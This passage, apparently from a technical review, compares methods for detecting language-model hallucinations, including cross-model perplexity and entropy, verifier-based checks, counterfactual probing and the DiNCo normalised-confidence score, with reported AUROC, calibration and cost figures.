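Perplexity and entropy can differ sharply. Gorbett and Jana use the example of a model that answers 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. If each year is one token, a verifier might give 1941 a probability of 0.95 and 1942 a probability of 0.05, while a second verifier gives 0.05 to each of twenty years, including 1942. The perplexity of the answer is 20 in both cases, but entropy is only 0.20 for the first verifier and 3.00 for the second. Perplexity is therefore high both when a verifier firmly contradicts the answer and when it is merely uncertain. Entropy detects the uncertainty but can miss a firm contradiction.

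Gorbett and Jana tested pairs of models from a set of seven open models, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. When Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50.

Cross-model perplexity failed for the same pair on TriviaQA when the question came with a passage to read, scoring 0.47 while cross-model entropy scored 0.84. When Qwen checked Mistral 7B on those questions, cross-model perplexity scored 0.42 and Mistral's own entropy 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. Shared gaps would explain a score near 0.5, but a score below 0.5 means that right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Wording may be part of the reason, since perplexity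 penalises a correct answer that the verifier would have phrased differently. MMLU answers are single letters, so they don't have this problem.

The researchers also compared their scores with methods that take more work. The next table shows averages over pairs in which the verifier was at least five percentage points more accurate than the target.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, from memory | GSM8K | Extra work |
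|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | none |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | verifier reads the answer |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 | verifier reads the answer |
| P(True) from the verifier | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | verifier reads the answer |
| Match with the verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | verifier writes an answer |
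| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | target writes ten more answers |

Asking these small verifiers whether the answer was true barely beat guessing on three of the four tests. Having the verifier answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers matched worked better than either reading score on all four. The difference was negligible on MMLU, so reading makes sense there because it takes less compute. The difference was much larger on arithmetic, because a verifier that only reads a wrong derivation may rate it as plausible, while working through the problem gives it a separate result to compare.

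### Check the doubtful answers or the confident ones?

If a second model is expensive, a user may want to consult it for only some questions. Xue and colleagues propose a two-stage check. The target model first answers the question ten times. The check accepts the answers if they agree closely and flags them if they vary widely. If agreement falls between those two thresholds, the second model also answers, and the check accepts or flags the answers based on how much the two models disagree. The thresholds come from a few hundred questions with known answers.

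They reason that very high or very low consistency is usually enough to judge an answer, so the verifier is more useful for the cases in between. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the two-stage check kept 70 percent of the possible gain while consulting the verifier on 40 to 49 percent of questions. Keeping 95 percent of the gain required consulting it on 72 to 87 percent of questions, a modest saving.

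Hamidieh and colleagues dispute the rule. They pooled the answers from all their tasks and sorted them by within-model uncertainty. In both the lowest third and the lowest 5 percent, the wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model uncertainty than the right ones. The difference shrank as the target model's answers became more varied. The same pattern appeared for each model and each task separately. On this evidence, a check that accepts every consistent answer skips the cases where other models would help most.

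Xue and colleagues want the best overall ranking of answers for a given number of verifier calls. Hamidieh and colleagues want to find wrong answers that look certain, and they consult every model on every question, so they don't have a limited number of calls to divide among questions. Neither group tested the other's rule for choosing questions with an equal number of calls.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 600 are highly consistent and 30 of those are wrong, while 300 are middling and 120 of those are wrong. With 300 verifier calls, a user could check all the middling answers, which include 120 errors, or half of the consistent ones, which would include only about 15. Xue's rule, which is to check the middling answers, is better by that count. But the user already has a reason to distrust those answers, and only another model would give a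 reason to distrust the 30 consistent answers that are wrong.

Part of the evidence against Xue's rule is also weaker than it looks. Cross-model uncertainty equals self-similarity minus cross-similarity. If self-similarity is only 0.40, the score can hardly exceed 0.40, however strongly the other models disagree. Some of the fading that Hamidieh and colleagues observed therefore comes from their formula. Xue's second stage uses the disagreement between the models without that subtraction, and the fading doesn't show that this measure stops working on doubtful answers. Hamidieh and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature than Xue's group, which makes a model repeat itself more, so some answers that look certain in their experiments would have looked only moderately certain in Xue's.

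The choice depends on how many of the consistent answers are wrong, and for strong models that number may be considerable. In the two-answer test by Kalai and colleagues, about 13 percent of the Gemini 3 Pro answers that passed were still wrong. Tan's finding that self-consistent errors persist as models grow also suggests this. With a weak model and a small budget, it is sensible to use verifier calls on the middle band. If the model is strong, or a confident mistake would do serious harm, at least some calls should check consistent answers.

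### Reading the verifier's hidden states

Tan and colleagues designed their own detector for those answers. A verifier reads the question and the target's answer, and a small neural network uses the verifier's activations at the last token to estimate whether the answer is wrong. A second network does the same with the target's activations. The final score combines them:

score = (1 − λ) × target's score + λ × verifier's score

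On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the networks were tested on the kind of questions they were trained on. When the researchers trained them on trivia and tested them on science, or the reverse, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83. These results are much better than semantic entropy's on the same errors, but the comparison is uneven because both networks are trained on answers already labelled right or wrong, and the combined score requires access to both models' internals. That requirement rules out most commercial chatbots as targets.

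When Qwen2.5-72B checked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the weight λ that worked best on the validation data was 1, which ignores the target's activations. With Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, the best λ was 0.85. The improvement seems to come mainly from the large verifier's own knowledge of the subject, with little gained by also examining the smaller model.

### Stronger or merely different

A verifier can help because it knows more than the target or because it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues partly separated these effects by testing four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors. The target's own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen raised that to 0.836, and a Llama of the same size raised it to 0.845. Verifiers of about 70 billion parameters reached 0.869 (Qwen) and 0.879 (Llama). Using a verifier from a different family helped at both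 sizes, but using a larger one helped more. With one target and one set of questions, gaps of 0.01 could easily be chance.

In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the benefit of a stronger verifier depended on the task. On MMLU, the accuracy gap between verifier and target had almost no correlation (0.12) with how well cross-model perplexity worked, and some of the best pairs were models of similar size from different developers. On TriviaQA with a passage, the correlation was 0.63, so stronger verifiers tended to do better. Xue and colleagues tested a verifier weaker than its target, which Gorbett and Jana did not, and found that it helped most when they consulted it on an intermediate share of questions. Detection was worse when they consulted it on every question.

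Hamidieh and colleagues also made altered copies of the target model by adding random noise to its parameters. Comparing the target with these copies sometimes improved detection, but on the whole less than comparing it with models from other developers.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) also provides direct evidence against using a model to check itself. Six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without being told which model had written them. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were higher when it had written the answer itself, even after the analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient and some models' errors being more convincing.

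However, a second model can also raise false alarms of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had models search AI-written output for errors. When a model reviewed its own output, 374 of its 1,480 findings (25 percent) were real errors, compared with 771 of 2,759 (28 percent) when other models reviewed it. The other models labelled 70 percent of their correct findings critical or major, compared with 55 percent in self-review. But they also gave those labels to 55 percent of their false alarms, compared with 28 percent in self-review. As a result, about a third of the other models' critical or major findings were correct, compared with nearly two fifths in self-review.

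If a verifier is much stronger than the model it checks, it may make more sense to have the verifier answer the questions itself. In the arithmetic tests, Qwen 7B solved 90 percent of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 54 percent. When they disagreed, Mistral was usually wrong, so taking Qwen's answer would have been simpler than flagging Mistral's. A strong verifier is more useful for checking if it only has to read the other model's answers, or if a user consults it on a fraction of the questions.

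### What the check costs

Xue and colleagues estimate the extra computation of their method, relative to checking the target's self-consistency, as:

extra cost = p × N(verifier) / N(target)

where p is the share of questions that go to the verifier and N is a model's number of parameters. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks every answer from a 7-billion-parameter one, the extra cost is ten times that of resampling the target. Consulting it on 78.5 percent of questions, which kept 95 percent of the gain on TriviaQA, still costs nearly eight times as much. With the roles reversed, checking every answer adds only 10 percent. Mixtral, a model that uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token, gave the best results when the budget was very small.

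Using several models of equal size need not require more computation than using one. Hamidieh and colleagues generated ten answers per question whether they used one model or several. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of five models beat twenty answers from the target model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.89 against 0.81, but their main results for the same task show a smaller advantage, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Loading several models does take extra time. On one graphics processor, generating ten answers from one model took 244 seconds, while generating two from each of five models took 392. With a processor for each model, it took about 78 seconds but used five times the hardware.

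Checking long answers sentence by sentence costs far more, because a judge has to compare every sentence with every sample. Goel and colleagues measured the cost of Finch-Zk on Claude 4 Sonnet's answers to graduate-level science questions. The figures below cover only detection, not correction.

| | Cost per answer | Multiple of the answer's cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | $0.010 | 1 | 11.1 s |
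| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | $0.278 | 28.9 | 12.2 s |
| Finch-Zk, 10 samples | $0.349 | 36.3 | 19.0 s |
| Finch-Zk, 10 samples, batched judging | $0.171 | 17.8 | 28.5 s |
| Finch-Zk, 3 samples | $0.120 | 12.5 | 19.2 s |
| Finch-Zk, 3 samples, batched judging | $0.078 | 8.1 | 24.5 s |

Checking an answer with a single model already accounts for most of the expense. SelfCheckGPT, which took its samples from one model, cost 29 times as much as the answer itself, and Finch-Zk cost about a quarter more than SelfCheckGPT. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rewording prompts. Batched judging, with one request per sample, halved the cost of the ten-sample version but took longer, presumably because separate requests can run at the same time. By comparison, letting Claude reason longer before answering cost 1.7 times as much as a normal answer and took 36.6 seconds.

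Taking fewer samples or batching the judging did not obviously make detection worse. On FELM, Finch-Zk's F1 for whole answers was 0.65 with either ten samples or three, and 0.72 with ten samples and batched judging. Using Claude 4 Sonnet for every sample, instead of four different models, lowered it only to 0.62, and the F1 for single sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.48. The FELM answers came from ChatGPT, so even the version with one sampler compared them with another developer's model. The small drop therefore shows the effect of replacing four outside models with one, not the effect of having no second model.

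## What does altering a statement reveal about a model's confidence?

Counterfactual probing compares a model's confidence in a statement with its confidence in altered versions of that statement. It needs no second model, but it takes many requests. An answer of eleven statements, with four altered versions of each, needs 55 confidence ratings. Feng reports an average processing time of 3.2 seconds per statement.

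### Four kinds of probe

Feng's program splits an answer into statements and uses prompt templates to have a language model write four counterfactual probes for each. A probe should be close in meaning to the original statement but factually wrong in one respect.

| Kind | What changes | Original | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | a name, relationship or attribute | Einstein developed the theory of relativity. | Newton developed the theory of relativity. |
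| Temporal | a date, duration or sequence | World War II ended in 1945. | World War II ended in 1944. |
| Quantitative | a number or measurement | The human heart has four chambers. | The human heart has three chambers. |
| Logical | a cause or inference | Rain causes wet streets. | Wet streets cause rain. |

Feng measured what each kind of probe contributes by leaving it out. Removing factual probes lowered F1 by 0.042 from the full method's 0.816, and removing any one of the other three kinds lowered it by 0.012 to 0.018. Some statements don't allow all four kinds. For example, "Rain causes wet streets" has no date or number to change, and Feng doesn't explain what the program does in such cases.

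### From confidence to verdict

The model then rates its confidence in the statement s and in each of the k probes c₁ to cₖ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the average absolute gap:

sensitivity = (|Conf(s) − Conf(c₁)| + … + |Conf(s) − Conf(cₖ)|) / k

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.97 to "World War II ended in 1945" and 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06 to versions with four other years. The gaps are 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.91, so the sensitivity, which is their average, is 0.93. Feng treats high sensitivity as a sign of robust knowledge and low sensitivity as a sign of hallucination. "Robust" here means that the model strongly prefers the original statement, so its confidence drops sharply when the statement changes.

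The program also computes a variance. A function f turns sensitivity and variance into an estimated probability of hallucination, and the program flags the statement if that estimate exceeds a threshold. Feng describes the function only as a "learned or heuristic weighting scheme" and doesn't say which confidences go into the variance, so anyone reproducing the detector has to choose both.

Variance among the four probes alone doesn't distinguish knowledge from ignorance. It is close to zero when the model rejects them all, as with a known truth, and exactly zero when the model gives each of them 0.6. It would be large if the model accepted one probe and rejected the rest, a useful sign that the model may prefer a rival to the original. Variance across the original and the probes together would mostly repeat what sensitivity already measures. The simplest detector uses only 1 − sensitivity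 as its hallucination score.

Feng obtained confidence estimates through OpenAI's programming interface but doesn't say whether they were stated numbers or token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that token probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. They took answers from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Replacing the model's answer with the dataset's correct one lowered the probability by an average of 0.46 after the original prompt, compared with 0.05 after the bare question. A sensitivity based on token probabilities could therefore be high simply because the model wrote the original statement but not the probes.

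### Truths that fail and falsehoods that pass

Invented confidence values can illustrate how sensitivity behaves, even without the missing function. The last column of the table gives the signed gap, which is the confidence in the statement minus the average confidence in its probes.

| Case | Confidence in the statement | Confidence in the probes | Sensitivity | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
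| Known truth | 0.97 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.93 | +0.93 |
| Unfamiliar fact | 0.60 | 0.60 for all four | 0 | 0 |
| Firmly held falsehood | 0.95 | 0.05 for all four | 0.90 | +0.90 |
| Recognised falsehood, false probes | 0.05 | 0.05 for all four | 0 | 0 |
| Recognised falsehood, single true probe | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.90 |

The detector flags a fact unfamiliar to the model even if it is true. The warning is reasonable, since the model has no better grounds for the statement than for its alternatives, but it counts as a false alarm when the statement is correct. A falsehood in which the model has high confidence passes, with almost the same sensitivity to alteration as a known truth.

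The detector also flags the recognised falsehood if all its probes are false, but the model's confidence of 0.05 was already low enough to reject the statement without probes. Probing adds most when the model assigns high confidence to a statement and almost as much to its rivals, because a check based on the statement's confidence alone would accept it.

In the last row, the model has written that a bridge opened in 1932, and the only probe gives the correct year, 1931. When asked about each year directly, the model strongly prefers 1931. The absolute value doesn't show which year the model prefers, so the sensitivity is 0.90 and the false statement passes. This can happen because models sometimes reject their own answers when asked to check them. With four probes, one true and three false, the sensitivity would be only 0.23, so the problem is worst when there are few probes.

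A signed gap fixes this case. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) had the same problem in *ADVICE*, where they trained models to state different confidence in right and wrong answers. One part of their training objective rewarded any difference between the two, even if the model was more confident in the wrong answer. They therefore added a term for confidence in the right answer minus confidence in the wrong one. Their training data identified the right answers, but a detector doesn't have that information, so its signed gap shows only which statement the model is more confident in.

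An average can also hide a single probe that the model rates above the original statement. If a model gives a false statement 0.90, the truth 0.95 and three other probes 0.05 each, the signed gap between the statement and the probes' average is still +0.63. Comparing the statement with its highest-rated probe instead gives −0.05, which shows that the model rates an alternative higher. But one bad probe can then decide the result. If a probe merely rewords a true statement, the detector may flag that statement because the model rates the new wording higher.

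### Feng's own examples

Feng illustrates the method with four statements that it detected as hallucinations.

| Kind | Statement | Sensitivity | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The Nile is the longest river at 7,000 km. | 0.72 | approximately 6,650 km |
| Temporal | The Berlin Wall fell in 1988. | 0.68 | around late 1989 |
| Quantitative | The human genome has 30,000 genes. | 0.71 | roughly 20,000–25,000 |
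| Logical | Vaccines directly cause herd immunity. | 0.64 | contribute through widespread immunization |

These sensitivities are high, although low sensitivity is supposed to signal a hallucination. If the hallucination score is 1 − sensitivity, the four statements would score between 0.28 and 0.36, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of them as hallucinations.

The Nile example is also inconsistent with the accompanying text. According to Feng, the program flagged the statement because of "minimal sensitivity" to the probe "The Amazon is the longest river at 7,000 km", but the table gives a sensitivity of 0.72. Both could be correct if the table averages four probes and only the Amazon one had a small gap. The other three gaps would then have to average about 0.96, close to the maximum, so the model would have to accept both river statements almost completely while rejecting the other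 three probes, or the reverse. The column may instead contain a different quantity, such as the hallucination score, under the wrong label.

The Amazon probe also changes the wrong part of the sentence, because it keeps the incorrect length. A model that has learned the Nile's length should give both versions low confidence, so the small gap between them would add no information beyond its low confidence in the original. A probe that changed only the length would test the doubtful claim. Feng lists statements with several related claims among the method's main causes of failure, and the Nile sentence is one such statement because it identifies the longest river and gives its length.

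Feng attributes the corrected length to "external validation". The program may have raised the alarm without outside sources, but the correction relied on one.

### How far confidence moves in practice

In the invented known truth, confidence was assumed to drop by more than 0.9 when a true statement became false. Kim and Kang measured much smaller changes. They gave the five models questions with answers and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models rated the dataset's correct answer only 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They rated the correct answer higher in 32 percent of pairs, the same in 46 percent and lower in 22 percent.

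Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of the answer than for an equally correct alternative. Taking absolute values can make this noise look like knowledge. If a change of wording raises confidence by 0.1 in one probe and lowers it by 0.1 in another, the signed gaps average to zero, but the sensitivity, which averages their absolute values, is 0.1.

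On questions they had got wrong, the models gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as the correct answer. A true statement and a false one might therefore both receive about 0.05 more confidence than a plausible wrong probe. The two averages come from different sets of questions, so they don't directly test Feng's detector, but they suggest that small models' confidence would do little to help it tell true statements from false ones.

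Seo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question and recorded how the model spread its probability over confidence levels from 0 to 9. The spread was nearly the same for most pairs of answers. Some of those answers may have meant the same thing, which would make similar confidence appropriate. Training the models with their method made confidence depend more on the answer. On trivia, the AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.77, but the training required labelled data and access to the model's parameters.

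A larger model separated right from wrong answers more clearly. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether they were correct. It accepted 98 percent of the correct ones but also 68 percent of the wrong ones. On a smaller set of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59 percent of its own wrong answers and only 31 percent of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o. If a test alters one of the model's own errors and the altered versions resemble GPT-4o's answers, the model would be more likely to accept the error than the alterations. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the model's own errors came mostly from questions it couldn't answer, while it could answer most of the questions paired with GPT-4o's wrong answers.

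A model can be more confident in a false answer than in the correct one. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that the small model Qwen2.5-3B got wrong with high confidence. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, it answered "architect", but he was a politician. The researchers replaced such answers with four alternatives and measured how much this reduced the model's internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

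| Replacement | Example | Average fall in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | 8.5 |
| Correct answer, reworded | political leader | 8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.7 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | board game | 8.7 |

The correct answer lowered confidence about as much as "board game" did. In these cases, neither sensitivity nor a signed gap would expose the error, even if one of the probes were true. The results don't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected questions on which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence.

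A model's confidence in a statement can also depend on whom the prompt attributes it to. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were usually more confident in multiple-choice answers attributed to them than in answers attributed to the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60 percent when they were attributed to the model. A detector should present the original and the probes in the same way, because it would partly measure this bias if it presented the original as the model's answer and the probes as someone else's.

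A sensitivity threshold that suits one model may not suit another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify an answer by a teenage author and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88, with a standard deviation of 5. If it rated factual statements this uniformly, altering nearly any of them would barely change its confidence, and a threshold chosen for a model whose confidence varies more would flag known truths.

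### Good probes and bad ones

Feng defines a probe as factually wrong, but nobody can guarantee that without knowing the truth. A program can instead try to generate a probe that is incompatible with the original, though this probe may be true if the original is false. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, accept true probes as long as they contradict the original. Their prompt for biographies tells the model to assume that a statement is accurate and write a similar but inaccurate one, which can produce a true statement if the assumption is wrong.

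They also publish the confidences for several examples, so Feng's formula can be applied to them. In one, they asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 17, but the correct number is three. Its confidence in 17, measured with P(True), was 0.85.

| Probe | Confidence | Gap from 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years (true) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 11 years | 0.90 | 0.05 |
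| Twenty years | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Eight years | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Four years | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Six years | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Two years | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 12 years | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 22 years | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The sensitivity over all nine probes is 0.23. Probing works here as Feng intended, because it shows that the rivals receive ratings similar to the 0.85 that looks reassuring on its own. But Feng's program uses only four probes, so the sensitivity of this one false answer could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.43, depending on which four the program wrote.

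A nearly correct answer can score just as low. When asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a confidence of 1.00, while the reference answer is "a machine gun". The model also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.97 to "a secret weapon", which doesn't contradict the original answer. Over nine probes, the sensitivity is 0.24, almost the same as for the false answer about the mufti.

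Small changes in a probe's text can greatly change a model's confidence. Qwen3-8B's confidence was 0.49 for the claim that Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. A probe that changed only the spelling of the title, to "Chandani", received 0.81. Another, which replaced Nandini with Chandni, received 0.07. The same sentence with stray asterisks received 1.00.

Probes that are too easy create the opposite problem. The claim that Koechlin played Nandini in *Titanic* received 0.00, but a model can reject it without knowing which part she played in the other film. Kumaran and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty using the same 1,929 questions. Gemma's average confidence was 0.31 for plausible wrong answers, 0.12 for clearly wrong answers on the same topic, and 0.06 for answers to unrelated questions. For a statement rated 0.90, probes with these average ratings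 would give sensitivities of 0.59, 0.78 and 0.84, so a program that writes easier probes could make a model look better informed.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a small language model to check each probe, and they give it less weight if it duplicates another probe or is compatible with the original. Removing these weights from their scoring method, which compares rival claims differently from Feng's, lowered the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.85 to 0.78. The check gave the misspelled film title no weight, but it gave full weight to both *Titanic* and the correct answer of three years, because each contradicts the original.

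## Can confidence in rival statements be turned into a reliable score?

When GPT-4.1 rated answers about the mufti's years in office, it gave high confidence to several numbers that can't all be right. Feng's sensitivity score measures how far those ratings are from the original one. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DiNCo), instead divides the model's confidence in a claim by its total confidence in the claim and its rivals.

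### Suggestibility

The method is meant to correct for suggestibility, a model's tendency to rate a claim more highly because it appears in the prompt. Suppose a model knows little about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. When asked about each claim separately, it may give 60 percent confidence to his being born in 1980 and 60 percent to his being born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that this isn't strictly irrational, because each rating responds to a different prompt, and a claim may be slightly more likely to be true if someone wrote it down. But a user who asks about only one of the years will see 60 percent and have no reason to doubt it.

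A model's bias towards answers attributed to itself can inflate its confidence in every rival statement at once. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that this bias raised P(True) by an average of 0.16. Over the four options of an exam question, that adds about 0.63 to a total that should be 1.

Suggestibility is useful for detection only if it is stronger where a model is ignorant. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and added up the ratings. Both the mean and the median total were higher on the questions it got wrong. If the model had recognised its own ignorance, those totals should have been near 0. If its errors had mostly been firm misconceptions, they should have matched the totals on the questions it got right. On SimpleQA's harder questions, GPT-4.1's totals also tended to be higher when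 its answer was wrong. The totals for right and wrong answers overlapped, however, and a substantial share of correctly answered questions also had totals above 1. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

### Dividing by the total

The correction follows from a simple model of the bias. Let f(c) be the confidence that a model reports in claim c, and g(c) the confidence it would have without the suggestion. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestion multiplies confidence by a factor β, which is about the same for all claims that answer the same question:

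f(c) = β × g(c)

If the claims exclude one another and cover every possibility, a coherent g must add up to 1. The reported confidences then add up to β, which gives the correction:

g(c) = f(c) / (sum of f over the claim and its rivals)

For example, if a model gives a claim 0.9 and two rivals 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 2.4 and the corrected confidence is 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375.

The assumption that confidence in rival claims is inflated by a common factor is hard to check. GPT-4.1 gave 0.90 to the claim that the mufti served 11 years and 0.22 to the claim that he served 12. Either the model's underlying confidence in 11 years was about four times as high, or its scores for two nearly identical claims were inflated by different factors.

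DiNCo never divides by less than 1. A total below 1 suggests that the list includes no answer the model believes, so there is no sign of inflation to correct. Without this limit, a claim with confidence 0.05 and two rivals at 0.01 each would score 0.71.

The correction does not lower a model's confidence in a firm misconception. If the model assigns 0.95 to a false claim and 0.02 to each of two rivals, the total is 0.99, so DiNCo divides by 1 and the claim keeps its 0.95. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates coherence from accuracy. Confidences that add up to one satisfy the rules of probability but may still be inaccurate.

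The correction works much better in the mufti example. The false answer of 17 years falls from 0.85 to 0.14, because the total over all candidates is 6.19. But if the model had given the correct answer, three years, its score would have fallen from 0.90 to about 0.15. As with sensitivity, a detector using this score would flag a correct guess too.

### Which rivals count

The total depends on the list of rivals. It is too small if the list leaves out answers that the model finds plausible, and too large if the list repeats one answer in different words.

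Wang and Stengel-Eskin find plausible rivals with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable word sequences instead of only one. They approximate this search for commercial models that reveal some token probabilities, and they ask models that return only text for a list of candidate answers. The model always rates each candidate in a separate request. If it saw all the candidates together, it could use arithmetic to make its ratings add up to 100 percent, which would hide the inconsistency that DiNCo relies on.

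A small entailment model, with 184 million parameters, then gives each rival two weights:

uniqueness = 1 / (sum, over all rivals on the list, of the probability that each one implies this rival)

contradiction = average probability that the claim contradicts the rival and that the rival contradicts the claim

total = f(claim) + sum of f(rival) × uniqueness × contradiction

The sum for uniqueness includes the rival itself, so two rivals with the same meaning get a weight of about one half each. In the question about the cello case, "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" had weights of 0.50 and 0.51, so together they counted as about one rival. "A secret weapon" hardly contradicts "a gun", so its confidence of 0.97 added only 0.05 to the total. The total was 5.91, and confidence in the nearly correct answer "a gun" fell from 1.00 to 0.17.

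These weights can't correct an arbitrary rating. For the claim that Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in *Chandni Chowk to China*, the rival statement with stray asterisks contributed 0.49 to a total of 1.48, and the score fell from 0.49 to 0.33. Without that rival, the score would have been about 0.48.

Removing the entailment model lowered the AUROC on trivia questions and raised the calibration error of the normalised confidence from 0.17 to 0.36. One would expect this if the list contains other wordings of the model's own answer. If a model gives 1.00 to both "Paris" and "the city of Paris", normalising cuts its confidence in a correct answer to 0.50. Replacing the entailment model with three others changed the results much less.

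### Adding self-consistency

The final DiNCo score is the average of the normalised confidence and self-consistency, which is the share of sampled answers, including the original, that match the original. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because a model may favour one answer when writing and another when judging. Among ten candidates per question, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also its highest-rated for only 592 of 1,000 questions.

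Suppose the model samples five more answers in the example with the score of 0.375, and three of them repeat the original. Four of the six answers then agree, so self-consistency is 0.67 and DiNCo gives 0.52. For the misconception, all five samples would probably repeat the error, so self-consistency would be 1 and DiNCo would give 0.975, slightly more than the model's own 0.95. An answer that the model repeats every time cannot score below 0.5, however many rivals the model also accepts.

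### Trivia, hard questions and biographies

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DiNCo with five samples and five rival statements per question, and compared it with self-consistency alone, which used ten samples. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and GPT-4.1 on slightly fewer SimpleQA questions.

| Score | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error |
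|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.817 | 0.240 | 0.644 | 0.547 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.819 | 0.149 | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Self-consistency | 0.785 | 0.236 | 0.750 | 0.220 |
| Normalised confidence alone | 0.853 | 0.171 | 0.729 | 0.164 |
| DiNCo | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.786 | 0.089 |
| Normalised confidence alone, text only | – | – | 0.607 | 0.213 |
| DiNCo, text only | – | – | 0.605 | 0.161 |

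On TriviaQA, DiNCo beat self-consistency by 0.094 in AUROC and the best simple score, which needs no extra answers, by 0.060. For the larger Qwen3-32B, DiNCo and plain P(True) had nearly the same AUROC (0.863 and 0.862), but DiNCo lowered the calibration error from 0.153 to 0.065. On SimpleQA, the probability of the answer's words separated GPT-4.1's right and wrong answers about as well as DiNCo did, but it was much worse calibrated.

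On TriviaQA, self-consistency for Qwen3-8B hardly improved with 100 samples and still fell short of DiNCo, although it took 7.6 times as much computation. With the normal budget of ten, DiNCo took 32 percent more computation than self-consistency, or 10 percent more when the model wrote and rated each rival in one conversation.

DiNCo also gives a user more thresholds to choose from. With P(True), a third of all pairs of answers had exactly the same confidence, many of them at or near 1. No threshold can separate tied answers, so a user who accepts one must also accept the other, even if it is false. With DiNCo, only 0.2 percent of pairs were tied.

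For longer text, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used FactScore, which splits biographies into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B wrote biographies of 183 people. DiNCo separated true from false claims about as well as self-consistency did, scoring 0.767 against 0.771 with Qwen and 0.793 against 0.787 with Gemma. DiNCo was again better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.076 against 0.162 with Qwen and 0.172 against 0.197 with Gemma. Some of the labels are questionable. In one biography of Kang Ji-hwan, the automated check marked "Kang Ji-hwan is dedicated" as correct and "Kang Ji-hwan has natural talent" as incorrect, a distinction that no detector of factual errors should be expected to reproduce.

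### Good calibration, poor ranking

DiNCo did much worse when it had only the model's text to work with, which is all that most users of commercial chatbots see. On SimpleQA, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.786 to 0.605, well below the 0.750 of self-consistency, which also needs only text. DiNCo's calibration error was still lower, at 0.161 against 0.220. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, DiNCo again had the lower AUROC, though by a smaller margin (0.697 against 0.748), and the lower calibration error (0.079 against 0.170).

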